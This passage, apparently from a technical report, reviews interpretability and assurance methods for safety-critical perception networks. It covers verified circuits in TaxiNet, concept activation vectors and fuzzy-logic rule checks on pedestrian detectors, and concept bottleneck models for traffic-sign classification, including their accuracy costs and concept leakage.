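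The tests covered four small networks, including a public version of TaxiNet that is much smaller than the one Boeing provided. It takes images of 27 by 54 pixels and has eight filters, which are small pattern detectors applied across the whole image. The table compares circuits found by sampling with circuits found by proof. The fourth column gives the share of sampled circuits that stayed within the accepted difference throughout the neighbourhood. All the circuits found by proof did so.

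| Network | Components | Size, by sampling | Sampled circuits that held | Size, by proof | Time, by proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

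Finding the sampled TaxiNet circuits took only a hundredth of a second, but more than 90% of them failed after tiny changes to the image. This is a serious concern for audits that test the link from component to decision on a few examples. The proofs give much better evidence for that link than a feature rule does, because they involve switching components off and bounding the effect.

However, the guarantee covers only a narrow range, with ε set to 0.005 for TaxiNet. When Hadad and colleagues doubled ε, the average circuit grew to 7.9 of the 8 filters. An auditor learns very little from a circuit that includes almost the whole network. Each circuit also applies only to the neighbourhoods of three sample images. The method does not show what any filter represents, so an auditor would still need something like Feature-Guided Analysis to connect the circuit to a requirement.

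Scaling up depends on the verification programs. Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, which won the field's 2026 competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on that competition, still describes neural network verification as "an open problem". It also notes that many of these programs assume exact arithmetic, while real networks run with rounded numbers. In borderline cases, a proof may therefore not hold for the version on the aircraft.

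Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a different guarantee that works on larger networks, including GPT-2 Small, a language model, and ResNet-101, an image classifier. They prove that the circuit for a concept will stay the same if someone changes a few of the examples that define it. Their method repeatedly deletes a random selection of the examples and searches for the circuit in what remains. It keeps a component only if nearly all the searches include it, and makes no decision about components on which the searches disagree. The number of examples that someone can add, remove or replace without affecting the decisions is

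r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋,

where p is the probability of deleting each example and τ is the share of searches that must agree. For instance, if p is 0.9 and τ is 0.95, then r is 5. The guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty, because the method estimates the level of agreement from a limited number of searches.

The resulting circuits were up to 56% more accurate and used up to 80% fewer components than ordinary ones. In a circuit for "African crocodile", the method kept a neuron that responds to teeth and left out one that responds to birds, which had presumably appeared in some of the pictures. But a neuron can be stable without being relevant. If nearly every picture of a crocodile also showed water, a neuron that responds to water could be just as stable as the one for teeth, and the method would keep it.

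## Pedestrian detectors: checking domain knowledge inside the network

A runway is a fairly simple scene, and ten features were enough for the TaxiNet study. The category "pedestrian" is much harder to break down because it has to include a child in a pushchair, a man in a Halloween costume and a woman in a wheelchair. In *Toward Requirements Specification for Machine-Learned Components*, Rahimi, Guo and colleagues (2019) proposed that developers write down the concepts that belong to the category, which they could then use to find gaps in the training images and in the trained network. This outlines a concept audit, but somebody still has to draw up the list and find out which of the concepts the network has learned.

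### Drawing up the list

Rahimi's group at Northern Illinois University later built such a list, largely by computer. In *A multi-level semantic web* (2021), Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues started with words that often appear within four words of "pedestrian" in Google's collection of books. They added related words from online dictionaries, which gave 1,207 different words. They kept the 303 closest in meaning to "pedestrian", collected 1.3 million tweets that contained "pedestrian" and one of these words, and extracted simple statements such as "bus hit wheelchair". The final list has 78 items and 339 relations between them.

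This method records what people write about pedestrians, which differs from what a detector has to recognise. The topics in the tweets included "collapsing bridge", "criminal gangs on street" and "drunk driver kills old man". People rarely mention something as obvious as a pedestrian having a head. The method is probably more useful for reminding experts of people they might forget, such as wheelchair users, than for listing visible body parts.

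Nobody in this process decides that the list is complete, and Barzamini and colleagues call any evaluation of its completeness "inconclusive". Instead, they compared the list with the objects another network recognised in six image collections, and asked one PhD researcher from outside the project to judge the matches. This gave a recall of between 52% and 63%. In a regulated project, the manufacturer would have to decide when the list was good enough and defend that decision to an assessor.

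One item on the list was "wheelchair", which was absent from 80% of the pedestrian and person datasets the team examined. The team added 608 images of people in wheelchairs to the training data of YOLOv5, an object detector, and tested it on 106 new ones. Recall rose from 87% to 94%, and precision rose from 15% to 76%. Some of the gain in precision may come from how the images were labeled. The correct answer was one box around the person and the chair together, which the original detector had never learned to draw.

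The group's next system also tested networks from the outside. In *B-AIS* (2022), Barzamini and Rahimi collected pictures of each kind of pedestrian on a similar list and checked whether a network recognised them. They argue that research on explaining networks lacks a benchmark for judging what a network has learned, and a concept list could provide one. But a test from the outside can show only that a detector misses people in wheelchairs, not why it does, for instance because the network treats anything with wheels as a bicycle.

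### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known way to look for a chosen concept inside a network. An auditor collects a set of images that show the concept, such as heads, and a set of random images. As few as 30 concept images can be enough. The auditor records one layer's activations for both sets and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the activations of the concept images.

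The higher an image's reading along v, the more likely it is to show a head. The next step is to measure how the network's output changes along the direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of activations for image x, and h is the part of the network that turns those activations into a pedestrian score. The gradient ∇h lists how quickly the score changes as each activation increases. Suppose the layer has two neurons and v = (0.6, 0.8). If the score rises by 2 per unit of the first neuron's activation and falls by 0.5 per unit of the second's, then S = 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. A small step of 0.1 towards "head" would raise the pedestrian score by about 0.08.

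Kim and colleagues summarise a whole class of images with the TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors"):

TCAV = (number of pedestrian images with S(x) > 0) / (number of pedestrian images)

If S is positive for 80 of 100 pedestrian images, the score is 0.8. The score does not measure the size of the effect, so a concept that barely changes the output can score as highly as one that dominates it. For a safety requirement such as "the crossing shall have little influence on the decision", an auditor would also need to report the values of S.

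Any two sets of images will produce a direction, even if both are random. To guard against meaningless results, Kim and colleagues train the classifier repeatedly, typically 500 times, with different random images each time. They accept the concept only if the TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5, the expected score for a direction unrelated to the class.

### A safety argument based on concepts

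Gesina Schwalbe and Martin Schels, who worked at the car-parts supplier Continental, made concepts part of the safety case that ISO 26262 requires. Their 2020 paper, *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, divides the claim that a network is unlikely to contain systematic faults into three parts: the network performs safely on a representative test set, it is robust to small changes in the input, and it uses the right concepts and relations between them. To support the third part, the manufacturer has to show that the network represents the essential concepts and reasons sensibly with them.

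They propose five steps:

1. Identify the concepts and relations that matter for the task.
2. Turn them into the vocabulary of a formal language.
3. Write rules in that language.
4. Check the rules automatically.
5. Retrain the network if it breaks them.

For the first step, Schwalbe and Schels suggest taking concepts from the programs that generate artificial driving scenes, or from networks that do similar tasks. A scene generator needs a model of a person with a head and legs, so it should be a better source of body-part concepts than tweets. But its designers may have left out wheelchairs too. Taking concepts from other networks is riskier, because an auditor could copy a spurious concept onto the list of valid ones.

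The rules can come from physics ("pedestrians usually don't fly"), from how objects are built ("a head usually belongs to a pedestrian") or from safety goals, such as detecting people equally well whatever the colour of their clothes. These rules are much closer to requirements than a list of concepts is, because a network can violate them.

Schwalbe and Schels did not test any of these rules. In their only experiment, they looked for digits inside a small network that classifies traffic signs, and they left pedestrians to future work. Schwalbe took up that work in a doctoral thesis, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022), which uses the example "eyes usually belong to an obstacle" and develops three kinds of check. An engineer can test whether the network represents relevant concepts and ignores irrelevant ones, such as a person's size. An engineer can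 also build a simpler, readable model that imitates the network, or check the network against logical rules.

### Checking a rule image by image

Some rules can be checked using only the network's normal output. The driving dataset *ROAD-R* (2022) comes with rules such as "A pedestrian cannot brake" and "A traffic light cannot brake", which a program can check against the labels a network assigns. Most pedestrian detectors output only "person" and a box, so checking a rule about eyes or arms also requires information from inside the network.

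Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, tested the rule "Heads and limbs belong to a person" on two detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1, using photographs from the COCO collection. For each of five body parts (eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle), they trained a small linear model on the activations of one layer, leaving the detectors unchanged. These models work like concept activation vectors but give a separate output for each position in the image, so they show where the network represents an arm, for example.

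In logical form, the rule for a pixel p is:

IsBodyPart(p) → there is a pixel q close to p with IsPerson(q)

The first half comes from the concept models and the second from the detector's boxes. Neither is simply true or false, because both have a confidence between 0 and 1. Schwalbe and colleagues therefore use fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. In one version, if a is the truth of the first half and b the truth of the second, the truth of the whole rule is

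1 − a + a × b.

Suppose the concept models are 90% confident that a pixel shows an arm, but the detector is only 20% confident that the pixel belongs to a person. The rule's truth is 1 − 0.9 + 0.18 = 0.28, low enough to raise an alarm. The detector may have missed somebody mostly hidden behind a parked car.

The rule has an important blind spot. If the network represents neither the arm nor the person, a and b are both close to 0, and the rule's truth is close to 1. A pedestrian whom the network misses completely therefore counts as consistent with the rule. The check also does not show that the detector uses the arm to find the person, only that it represents both. (Later work on a radio-network controller tests the use of concepts directly.)

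The rule's truth, averaged over the test images, was 0.991 to 0.994 for Mask R-CNN and 0.975 to 0.988 for EfficientDet, depending on the version of the logic. These averages can't be read as violation rates because they include every pixel, and a patch of sky satisfies the rule because it contains no body part. The average could therefore be 0.99 even if the detector missed several pedestrians. Schwalbe and colleagues do not give a simple count of images that break the rule. The scores are more useful for comparing detectors, and Mask R-CNN, which locates people more accurately, correctly scores higher than EfficientDet.

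The team also tested whether broken rules indicate detection mistakes. They counted an image as faulty if the parts of people that the detector missed filled at least half of any square about the size of a head. Given one faulty and one fault-free image, the best versions of the monitor gave the faulty one the higher alarm score about 63% of the time for Mask R-CNN and 70% for EfficientDet, compared with 50% for guessing.

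For EfficientDet, one alarm threshold caught at least 98% of the faulty images, with a precision of at least 60%. The published scores suggest that more than half of EfficientDet's test images were faulty, so an alarm on every image would do nearly as well. A stricter threshold had a precision of at least 95% but caught only about one faulty image in ten. A carmaker could use such a monitor to select images for engineers to examine, but could not rely on it to catch missed pedestrians on the road.

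A second rule, "A person should have a body part", is used to catch the opposite mistake, where the detector reports a person who is not there. The monitor ranked these false detections well, but they were so rare that it was hard to find them without many false alarms. By the team's definition, 1.6% of Mask R-CNN's detections and 0.03% of EfficientDet's were false. Even at the best threshold, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was at most 0.25 for Mask R-CNN and 0.12 for EfficientDet.

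The most useful results came from looking at the images with the lowest scores. Mask R-CNN sometimes drew too small a box when an object split the visible part of a person's body into separate pieces, and it seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden. Engineers can act on these findings, for instance by adding training images of partly hidden people. The findings could also count as triggering conditions under ISO 21448.

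Schwalbe and colleagues acknowledge that rule writers may build in their own assumptions about anatomy. Under a rule that every pedestrian has two legs, for example, a correct detection of an amputee would count as suspicious. Retraining the network to obey the rule could then make it less safe for amputees.

### Searching for inputs that break a rule

A check on test images finds only the violations that happen to occur in them. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose searching for violations instead. Their example is the rule that a red, octagonal object with the right label is a stop sign. The search starts from an ordinary image x and looks for the smallest change ε that makes the network break the rule:

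minimise the size of ε, subject to: the rule is false for x + ε

The concept readings come from small linear models attached to the network, as in the earlier experiments. Fuzzy logic turns the rule into a smooth function of the image, so existing attack programs can use its gradient to search for images that violate the rule.

An ordinary attack is designed only to change the final output. For a pedestrian detector, it might erase the network's representation of the head, after which the detector would also miss the person. An attack on the rule "a head belongs to a pedestrian" has to preserve the representation of the head and still make the detector miss the pedestrian. Such an example would be more informative because it would show that the network can represent a head and still fail to detect the pedestrian it obviously belongs to.

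Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that ordinary attacks are a special case of their method and that adding concepts to a rule can only reduce the set of outputs that count as a successful attack. They expect this to make the search more efficient. The proof does not establish that, because a smaller set of outputs can also be harder to reach. They also expect the examples their method finds to be especially useful for retraining, but retraining could damage the concept readings on which the method depends.

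All of this is still untested. The experiments planned in the paper use handwritten digits, traffic signs and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and none involves pedestrians. For now, a manufacturer could cite the method as a promising way to find test cases. But a search that finds no violations would not be evidence that a detector obeys its rules, because the search covers only small changes to images already chosen and may miss violations even among those.

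### Whether the direction represents the concept

All these methods assume that the direction an auditor finds represents the concept. In 2023, Ramaswamy and colleagues objected that the direction depends on the example images, and that some concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain.

The direction found for a concept depends on the example pictures used to find it. Kim and colleagues found a direction for "CEO" and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three pictures showed pinstripes, presumably because the example photographs showed people in suits. Similarly, if an auditor's pictures of heads all come from pedestrians at zebra crossings, the "head" direction may partly represent stripes on the road. The auditor would then approve the spurious concept that the audit was meant to find.

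Repeating the training 500 times does not solve this problem. Each run uses new random images but the same concept images, so a bias in the concept images affects every run. Sorting fresh images along the direction is a better safeguard, because an auditor who sees crossings without people near the top of the ranking will know that something is wrong.

Marking the position of each concept, as Schwalbe and colleagues do, should also help. The rest of the photograph then provides counterexamples, so a crossing in the background counts as "not an arm". Marking positions cannot separate things that are in the same place, such as a wrist and a sleeve. An assessor could reasonably ask an applicant to repeat the audit with example images from several independent sources and report how much the results change.

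The pedestrian experiments support the objection about difficulty. The table shows the overlap between each reading and the correct area, calculated as their shared area divided by their combined area. A perfect match scores 1.

| What the reading locates | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Person (the detector's own output) | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Eye | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Arm | 0.33 | 0.31 |
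| Leg | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Ankle | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Wrist | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Both detectors locate whole people far better than the concept models locate any body part. The comparison is somewhat unfair to small parts, because shifting the outline of a wrist by a few pixels can remove most of the overlap, while the same shift barely changes the overlap for a whole person. The rule also does not need an exact outline. But with scores this low, some of the apparent violations probably come from errors in the concept models rather than faults in the detectors.

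Later work has not removed this difficulty. Dankworth and Schwalbe say concept readings are noisy and expect it will usually be easier to make the readings wrong than to break the network's logic. They also cite studies in which tiny changes to an image made concept-based tools give misleading results. If their search finds a violation, an engineer will have to check whether the network made an illogical decision or the concept model detected a head that is not there.

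A low score does not prove that the network lacks the concept either. In the traffic-sign experiment, Schwalbe and Schels tried several ways of finding the digit "3" in the same network, which classified 98.2% of signs correctly. With one training method, the overlap was 0.09 when they trained the concept model from scratch and 0.47 when they first trained it on a simpler task. An auditor who finds no direction for "wheelchair" should therefore try other layers and training methods, and test the detector on pictures of wheelchair users, before concluding that the network never learned the concept.

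## A traffic-sign classifier built on specified concepts

The pedestrian experiments suggest that an auditor who searches a trained network for a concept may miss one that is there. A concept bottleneck model avoids this search because its developers choose the concepts in advance and train the model to predict them. The model then derives its answer from those predictions alone. Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, trained such a model to classify German traffic signs and built an assurance case around its concepts.

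The example is a car that drives itself on the highway and hands control to the driver when it recognises a roadwork sign. If it misses the sign, it may enter the construction zone without warning the driver.

### From one requirement to six

The original requirement is "Roadwork signs shall be detected." For an ordinary network, the team refined this into a minimum recall and a minimum precision for roadwork signs. This specification names the sign but doesn't describe the particular white triangle people have in mind when they write "roadwork sign." This is a semantic gap, a difference between what people intend a system to do and what they explicitly specify.

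With a concept bottleneck model, the team could add four requirements about the sign's appearance. All six apply to images of roadwork signs.

| Requirement | What must reach a set threshold |
|---|---|
| SR1.1 | Recall for the sign |
| SR1.2 | Precision for the sign |
| SR1.3 | Recall for "main colour white" |
| SR1.4 | Recall for "border colour red" |
| SR1.5 | Recall for "triangular shape" |
| SR1.6 | Recall for "construction-site symbol" |

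Costa de Araujo and colleagues do not choose the thresholds or report the recall for the four concepts. The paper therefore shows how to write such requirements, but not that the model meets them. The thresholds for the concepts would have to be stricter than the one for the sign. If the model found each of the four concepts in 99% of roadwork images and its errors were independent, it would find all four in only about 96% of them (0.99⁴). To find all four in 99% of the images, it would need a recall of about 99.75% for each concept.

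The team wrote the full list of concepts by going through the 43 types of sign in a public dataset. The list happens to contain 43 concepts too, in five groups: main colour, border colour, shape, number and symbol. Each type of sign has its own combination of concepts. Traffic signs are a much easier case than pedestrians, because people designed them to differ in ways that drivers can see and name.

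### The two-stage model

The first stage, g, is a large image network that gives each concept a score between 0 and 1. A program then rounds each score to 0 or 1. The second stage, f, is a small network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and it receives only the 43 rounded values:

bᵢ = 1 if gᵢ(x) ≥ 0.5, and 0 otherwise; answer = f(b₁, b₂, …, b₄₃)

Here x is the image and gᵢ(x) is its score for concept i. The team trained the first stage on concept labels, then trained the second stage on the rounded outputs of the first.

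The design now includes two of the four links in a concept audit. Each concept has its own component, and the components determine the decision because the second stage receives nothing else. All 43 components at this point in the model have names, so none are unexpected. But the first stage is a large network with untraced weights, and Costa de Araujo and colleagues concede that it can still be considered a black box. We can see how the model gets from "construction-site symbol" to "roadwork sign", but still not how it recognises the symbol.

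### Runtime rules and the assurance case

A program can also use the concept values to check the model while the car is driving. The team proposes that every sign must have exactly one main colour and exactly one shape, and at most one border colour, three numbers and three symbols. In one test image, the model found no colour or shape on a partly hidden priority-road sign and classified it as "No entry". The missing colour and shape broke two of the rules, so the program could have raised an alarm.

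The requirements, rules and test results go into an assurance case drawn as a diagram of linked boxes in Goal Structuring Notation, which AMLAS also uses. A goal is a claim the manufacturer has to support. A strategy explains how smaller goals support a larger one, and a solution is a piece of evidence, such as a test report. Other boxes give context and assumptions. A reviewer can start from the main claim at the top and follow the lines down to the evidence.

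Costa de Araujo and colleagues started from a general argument that Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd published in 2023. Its top goal, G1, is that the machine-learning system satisfies its safety requirements in the defined context. The strategy is to show that developers have found and reduced the system's weaknesses during specification, design and operation. Five smaller goals support this.

| Goal | Claim | What the concepts add |
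|---|---|---|
| G2 | Developers have dealt with gaps in the specification | A description of each sign by its visible features |
| G3 | The training and test data are sufficient | No specific claim, although concept labels can help to check coverage |
| G4 | The design deals with weak performance | A middle layer that engineers can inspect, and rules for its values |
| G5 | Tests show that the model meets its safety requirements | Requirements for individual concepts |
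| G6 | The system detects and handles problems in operation | The same rules, checked while the car is driving |

### Results over 50 runs

The team trained the concept model 50 times with different random starting weights, and did the same with an ordinary network of the same design as the first stage. Precision and recall are averages over the 43 types of sign.

| | Concept model, average | Ordinary network, average | Concept model, best | Ordinary network, best |
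|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.3% | 99.1% | 98.2% | 99.6% |
| Precision | 96.7% | 98.7% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| Recall | 95.7% | 98.6% | 97.6% | 99.3% |

The drop in recall is about three percentage points, but it roughly triples the number of missed signs. On average, the concept model misses about 43 of every 1,000 images of a given sign, while the ordinary network misses about 14. For roadwork signs, the average difference in recall was about two percentage points.

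To check whether the model's labels agree with its concepts, the team sorted the 12,630 test images by whether the model got the label right and whether it got every concept right. The totals imply an accuracy of 97.7%, so they seem to come from a single run.

| | All concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | 12,288 | 57 |
| Label wrong | 0 | 285 |

Costa de Araujo and colleagues regard the zero as evidence of coherence between concepts and labels, but it is fairly weak evidence. Each type of sign has one fixed combination of concepts, so the second stage only has to learn a table with 43 rows. The zero shows that the second stage learned this table, but not how the first stage recognises a red border.

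The 57 images are more informative. They make up one in six of the 342 images with a concept error, and in each the model gave the right answer with a wrong explanation. In one, it correctly recognised the end of an 80 km/h speed limit but also reported a red border that wasn't there, perhaps because of the dark background. This may only mean that the second stage tolerates small mistakes, which is useful, but the explanation would have misled a reviewer who relied on it.

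The team also proposes measuring how serious a failure is by counting the wrong concepts, a number known as the Hamming distance:

h = |b₁ − c₁| + |b₂ − c₂| + … + |b₄₃ − c₄₃|

Here the c's are the correct values. A badly degraded image of a snow warning had a distance of 7, and the model classified it as "Keep right". The distance is a good way to find images that the model completely misread, but it does not measure danger. The one roadwork sign that the best concept model missed had a distance of only 1.

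### The missed roadwork sign

In that image, the model correctly detected a white main colour, a red border and a triangular shape, but missed the construction-site symbol. Those three features with no symbol are the combination for a Yield sign, so the second stage classified the image as "Yield".

An engineer can trace the failure directly to requirement SR1.6 and look for more training images in which the symbol is hard to see. With an ordinary network, the engineer would know only that the answer was wrong.

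However, the runtime rules would not have caught the mistake. The model's output was one main colour, one border colour, one shape, no numbers and no symbols, which breaks none of the rules. The misread snow warning would also have passed, because a blue, round sign with an arrow is valid. The rules can catch only impossible combinations, but the most dangerous errors may be those that turn one valid sign into another. This weakens the support for goal G6.

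On these figures, traceability does not seem worth the lost recall if the concept model replaces the ordinary network. The explanation comes after the car has missed the sign, and the average concept model misses more signs. A moving camera would see each sign in several frames, which should help both models, but a symbol covered in mud may be unreadable in all of them. The best concept model is more competitive and missed only one roadwork sign. But the team chose it by its test results, which are therefore probably a little optimistic.

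A carmaker could instead run both models and alert the driver if either one reports roadworks. This should recover most of the recall, but it would add some false alarms and require more computing. The assurance case would also have to cover an ordinary network, and the concepts would explain only one of the two models.

### A separate network for each concept

Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models*, used the same dataset and found why roadwork signs are easily mistaken for Yield signs. Before training, they counted how many concepts separate each pair of signs. Yield differed by one concept from 14 of the 15 other triangular signs, so a classifier that missed one symbol could mistake almost any warning sign for Yield.

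The original list left out the fact that the triangle on a Yield sign points down, so they replaced "triangular" with two concepts, one for each direction. This increased the distance between Yield and those 14 signs from one to three. If the model now missed the construction-site symbol, it would detect only a white, upward-pointing triangle with a red border. That combination is two concepts away from Yield, but one away from both Roadwork and the 13 other warning signs with a single symbol, so the model might still choose the wrong warning. However, no valid sign has this combination, so a new rule that every upward-pointing triangle needs a symbol would catch the error.

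Heidemann and colleagues tested the change by adding random errors to the correct concept labels. With up to 5% of the values wrong, accuracy for Yield fell much less than before, while the other signs were barely affected. They did not test the change on the missed roadwork image. Even so, it shows that engineers can find and correct a weakness in a concept list much as they would in a written requirement.

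They also trained a separate network for each concept, which they call a modular concept model. Engineers can improve one concept's network without changing the others. The team added images from African, Arabic and Belgian datasets to the training data for four weak concepts. Accuracy for the general "attention" symbol rose from 91.1% to 95.5%, and accuracy in classifying the signs themselves rose from 97.66% to 97.83%. In a certification project, the test results for the 40 unchanged networks would remain valid, but the manufacturer would have to test the combined system again.

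The best version chose the sign whose correct combination of concepts was closest to the concept scores. This step has no trained weights, so a reviewer can check it completely. It was 96.0% accurate with rounded scores and 97.7% accurate with the original ones. Rounding loses useful information because it turns scores of 0.45 and 0.01 both into 0, even though a symbol with the first score is probably there and one with the second probably isn't.

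### Concept leakage

Costa de Araujo and colleagues could probably also have gained accuracy by skipping the rounding. They rounded the scores to avoid concept leakage, in which a concept's score carries information about the answer beyond whether the concept is present. Suppose the score for "triangular" is usually 0.97 for roadwork signs and 0.91 for Yield signs. Both scores mean that the sign is triangular, but the second stage could learn to tell the signs apart from the difference. An engineer would conclude that the model had relied on the shape, when it had relied on the difference between the scores. Leakage is the main objection to concept bottleneck models because it makes a concept's name an unreliable guide to what its score contains.

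In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem with knee X-rays. The task was to grade arthritis using ten medical concepts. They trained models with only one concept each and compared each model with a predictor that received the true value of that concept. For one concept, this predictor had a typical error of 0.80 grades. A model with both stages trained together had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 it achieved with all ten concepts, so the single score must have contained far more information than its name suggested. When the team trained the first stage separately, the error was 0.75 or more.

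Training the two stages separately means the first is not optimized to encode extra information about the task in its scores, but Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that such information can still leak through. They trained a model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were then false for every image, so a model that used them properly would be right half the time. Theirs was right 69% of the time, even though the first stage had been trained without reference to the task. Its scores reflected how closely each image resembled a 4 or a 5, which gave the second stage some information about whether the digit was odd or even.

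### What rounding does and doesn't prevent

Rounding the scores removes most of these fine differences. To test how much information is left, Mahinpei and colleagues used meaningless concepts. Each concept split images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 into two groups at a random place in the space of pixel values. The table shows how often a model could tell odd digits from even ones.

| Number of random concepts | With yes-or-no values | With unrounded scores |
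|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that leakage may always be a problem, even with yes-or-no values. By contrast, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, hold that a model with yes-or-no concepts and separately trained stages cannot leak, by definition. They disagree mostly about what "leakage" means. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as information about the answer that the unrounded scores contain and the yes-or-no values do not. The 78.3% is not leakage by that definition, but it is still a warning to auditors, because a model can do well with yes-or-no concepts that mean nothing.

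The traffic-sign model does not quite meet the conditions that Parisini and colleagues set, because its second stage learned from the predicted concepts instead of the true ones. The second stage could therefore learn to use the first stage's consistent mistakes. For example, if the first stage often reported a false red border on one type of sign, the second stage could use that error to identify the sign. The effect is probably small, since nothing in the training rewarded the first stage for making useful mistakes.

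The concept labels are a bigger worry. Costa de Araujo and colleagues labelled each type of sign, not each image, so every roadwork image has the label "construction-site symbol" even if something covers the symbol. The symbol also appears on only one type of sign, so even with rounding, a network could learn to recognise the whole sign and then mark the symbol as present.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found this kind of shortcut in models trained on a standard set of bird photographs, where each species also usually has a single list of concepts. A simple classifier identified the species from a standard concept model's scores 69.0% of the time, or 68.5% after the scores were rounded. Another model computed each concept from a small patch of the image, but its scores for the body, wings and tail depended mostly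 on the bird's head. The head is a good way to identify the species, which determines all the labels. When the team trained this model on labels for individual photographs, it used the correct part of the image more often.

Labels assigned by type are much more accurate for traffic signs than for birds, because every roadwork sign has the same design, while birds of one species vary. But the network could still learn the shortcut. Saralajew and colleagues tested for it by blurring the relevant part of the bird and checking whether the concept's score fell. A carmaker could do the same by covering the construction-site symbol. The symbol's value should then change to 0, and the red border's value should stay at 1.

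### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

Leakage is easy to overlook. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that it does not reduce a model's accuracy and that even accurate concepts can leak. Parisini and colleagues tested two models that identified both the concepts and the answers perfectly in images of simple shapes. When the team replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should make no difference, one model was unaffected, but the other's accuracy ended up 67 percentage points below the best possible.

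They propose a leakage score for each concept:

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

Here c is the concept's true value, ĉ is the model's score for it and y is the answer. I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. If the true concept removes 20% of that uncertainty and the model's score removes 50%, the leakage score is 0.3. An auditor could set a limit on leakage for each concept, much like the recall thresholds for roadwork signs.

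An auditor who finds a low leakage score would also have to confirm that changing the concepts changes the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated average scores for four designs. The lowest was 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck model. The concepts in the lowest-scoring design leak almost nothing because it predicts the answer from the image and does not use them.

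Other researchers have tried to prevent leakage during training. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a penalty for any information in a component beyond what its concept requires. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) presents a design that also learns which concepts tend to occur together, and tests it by shuffling the concept labels among the images. Shuffled labels have no connection to the images, so a model that uses only its concepts should do no better than chance. The new design showed no sign of leakage, while an existing one that does not need human concept labels leaked strongly. The shuffling test would be easy to repeat on the traffic-sign model.

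### Whether the accuracy loss persists

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which introduced the design, reported errors comparable to those of ordinary networks. Some of that accuracy may have come through leakage. When Saralajew and colleagues later limited each concept to a small patch of the image, the accuracy they could recover from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to the 37.5% they achieved using only the concepts that people had marked in each photograph. The restricted model was also worse at recognising the concepts, which may explain part of the drop.

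The accuracy loss depends heavily on whether the concept list is complete. It is under two percentage points for traffic signs, where the concepts define the sign. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports tests of bird classifiers given only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A model designed not to leak information was 47.6% accurate, while one with 500 additional unnamed components reached 73.3%.

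Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so some leakage is necessary and can be "benign" if the model still responds correctly when a person corrects a concept. To encourage this, the training penalises wrong answers the model gives after its predicted concepts are replaced with the true ones. The leaky model recognised the named concepts about as well as the other model. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted components for each species.

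This is a good argument for a tool that helps people identify birds, but a much weaker one for a safety requirement. Together, the 500 unnamed components evidently contribute a great deal, even if few are among the top five. None traces to a requirement, so they resemble functions in a program that no reviewer can account for. Parisini and colleagues recommend checking for this problem before building the model, by training several classifiers on the true concept labels. If none is accurate enough, the developers need more concepts, and if they cannot get them, they should conclude that the task does not suit this approach.

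## NASA's proposal to read perception networks through a vision-language model

Searching a trained network for concepts can require many labelled images; the pedestrian experiments needed them for every body part. In *Fighting AI with AI*, Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025) propose avoiding this labelling by using a vision-language model such as CLIP, which has already learned to match images with words. All three work at NASA's Ames Research Center, and two of them helped develop Prophecy, the tool that produced the neuron rules for TaxiNet.

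NASA's proposal has two parts. REACT turns English requirements into formal ones and generates tests from them. SemaLens checks images and perception networks against the concepts in those requirements. The paper describes a research idea and reports no evaluation, so the evidence comes from other work on the individual pieces.

### From English to a formal requirement

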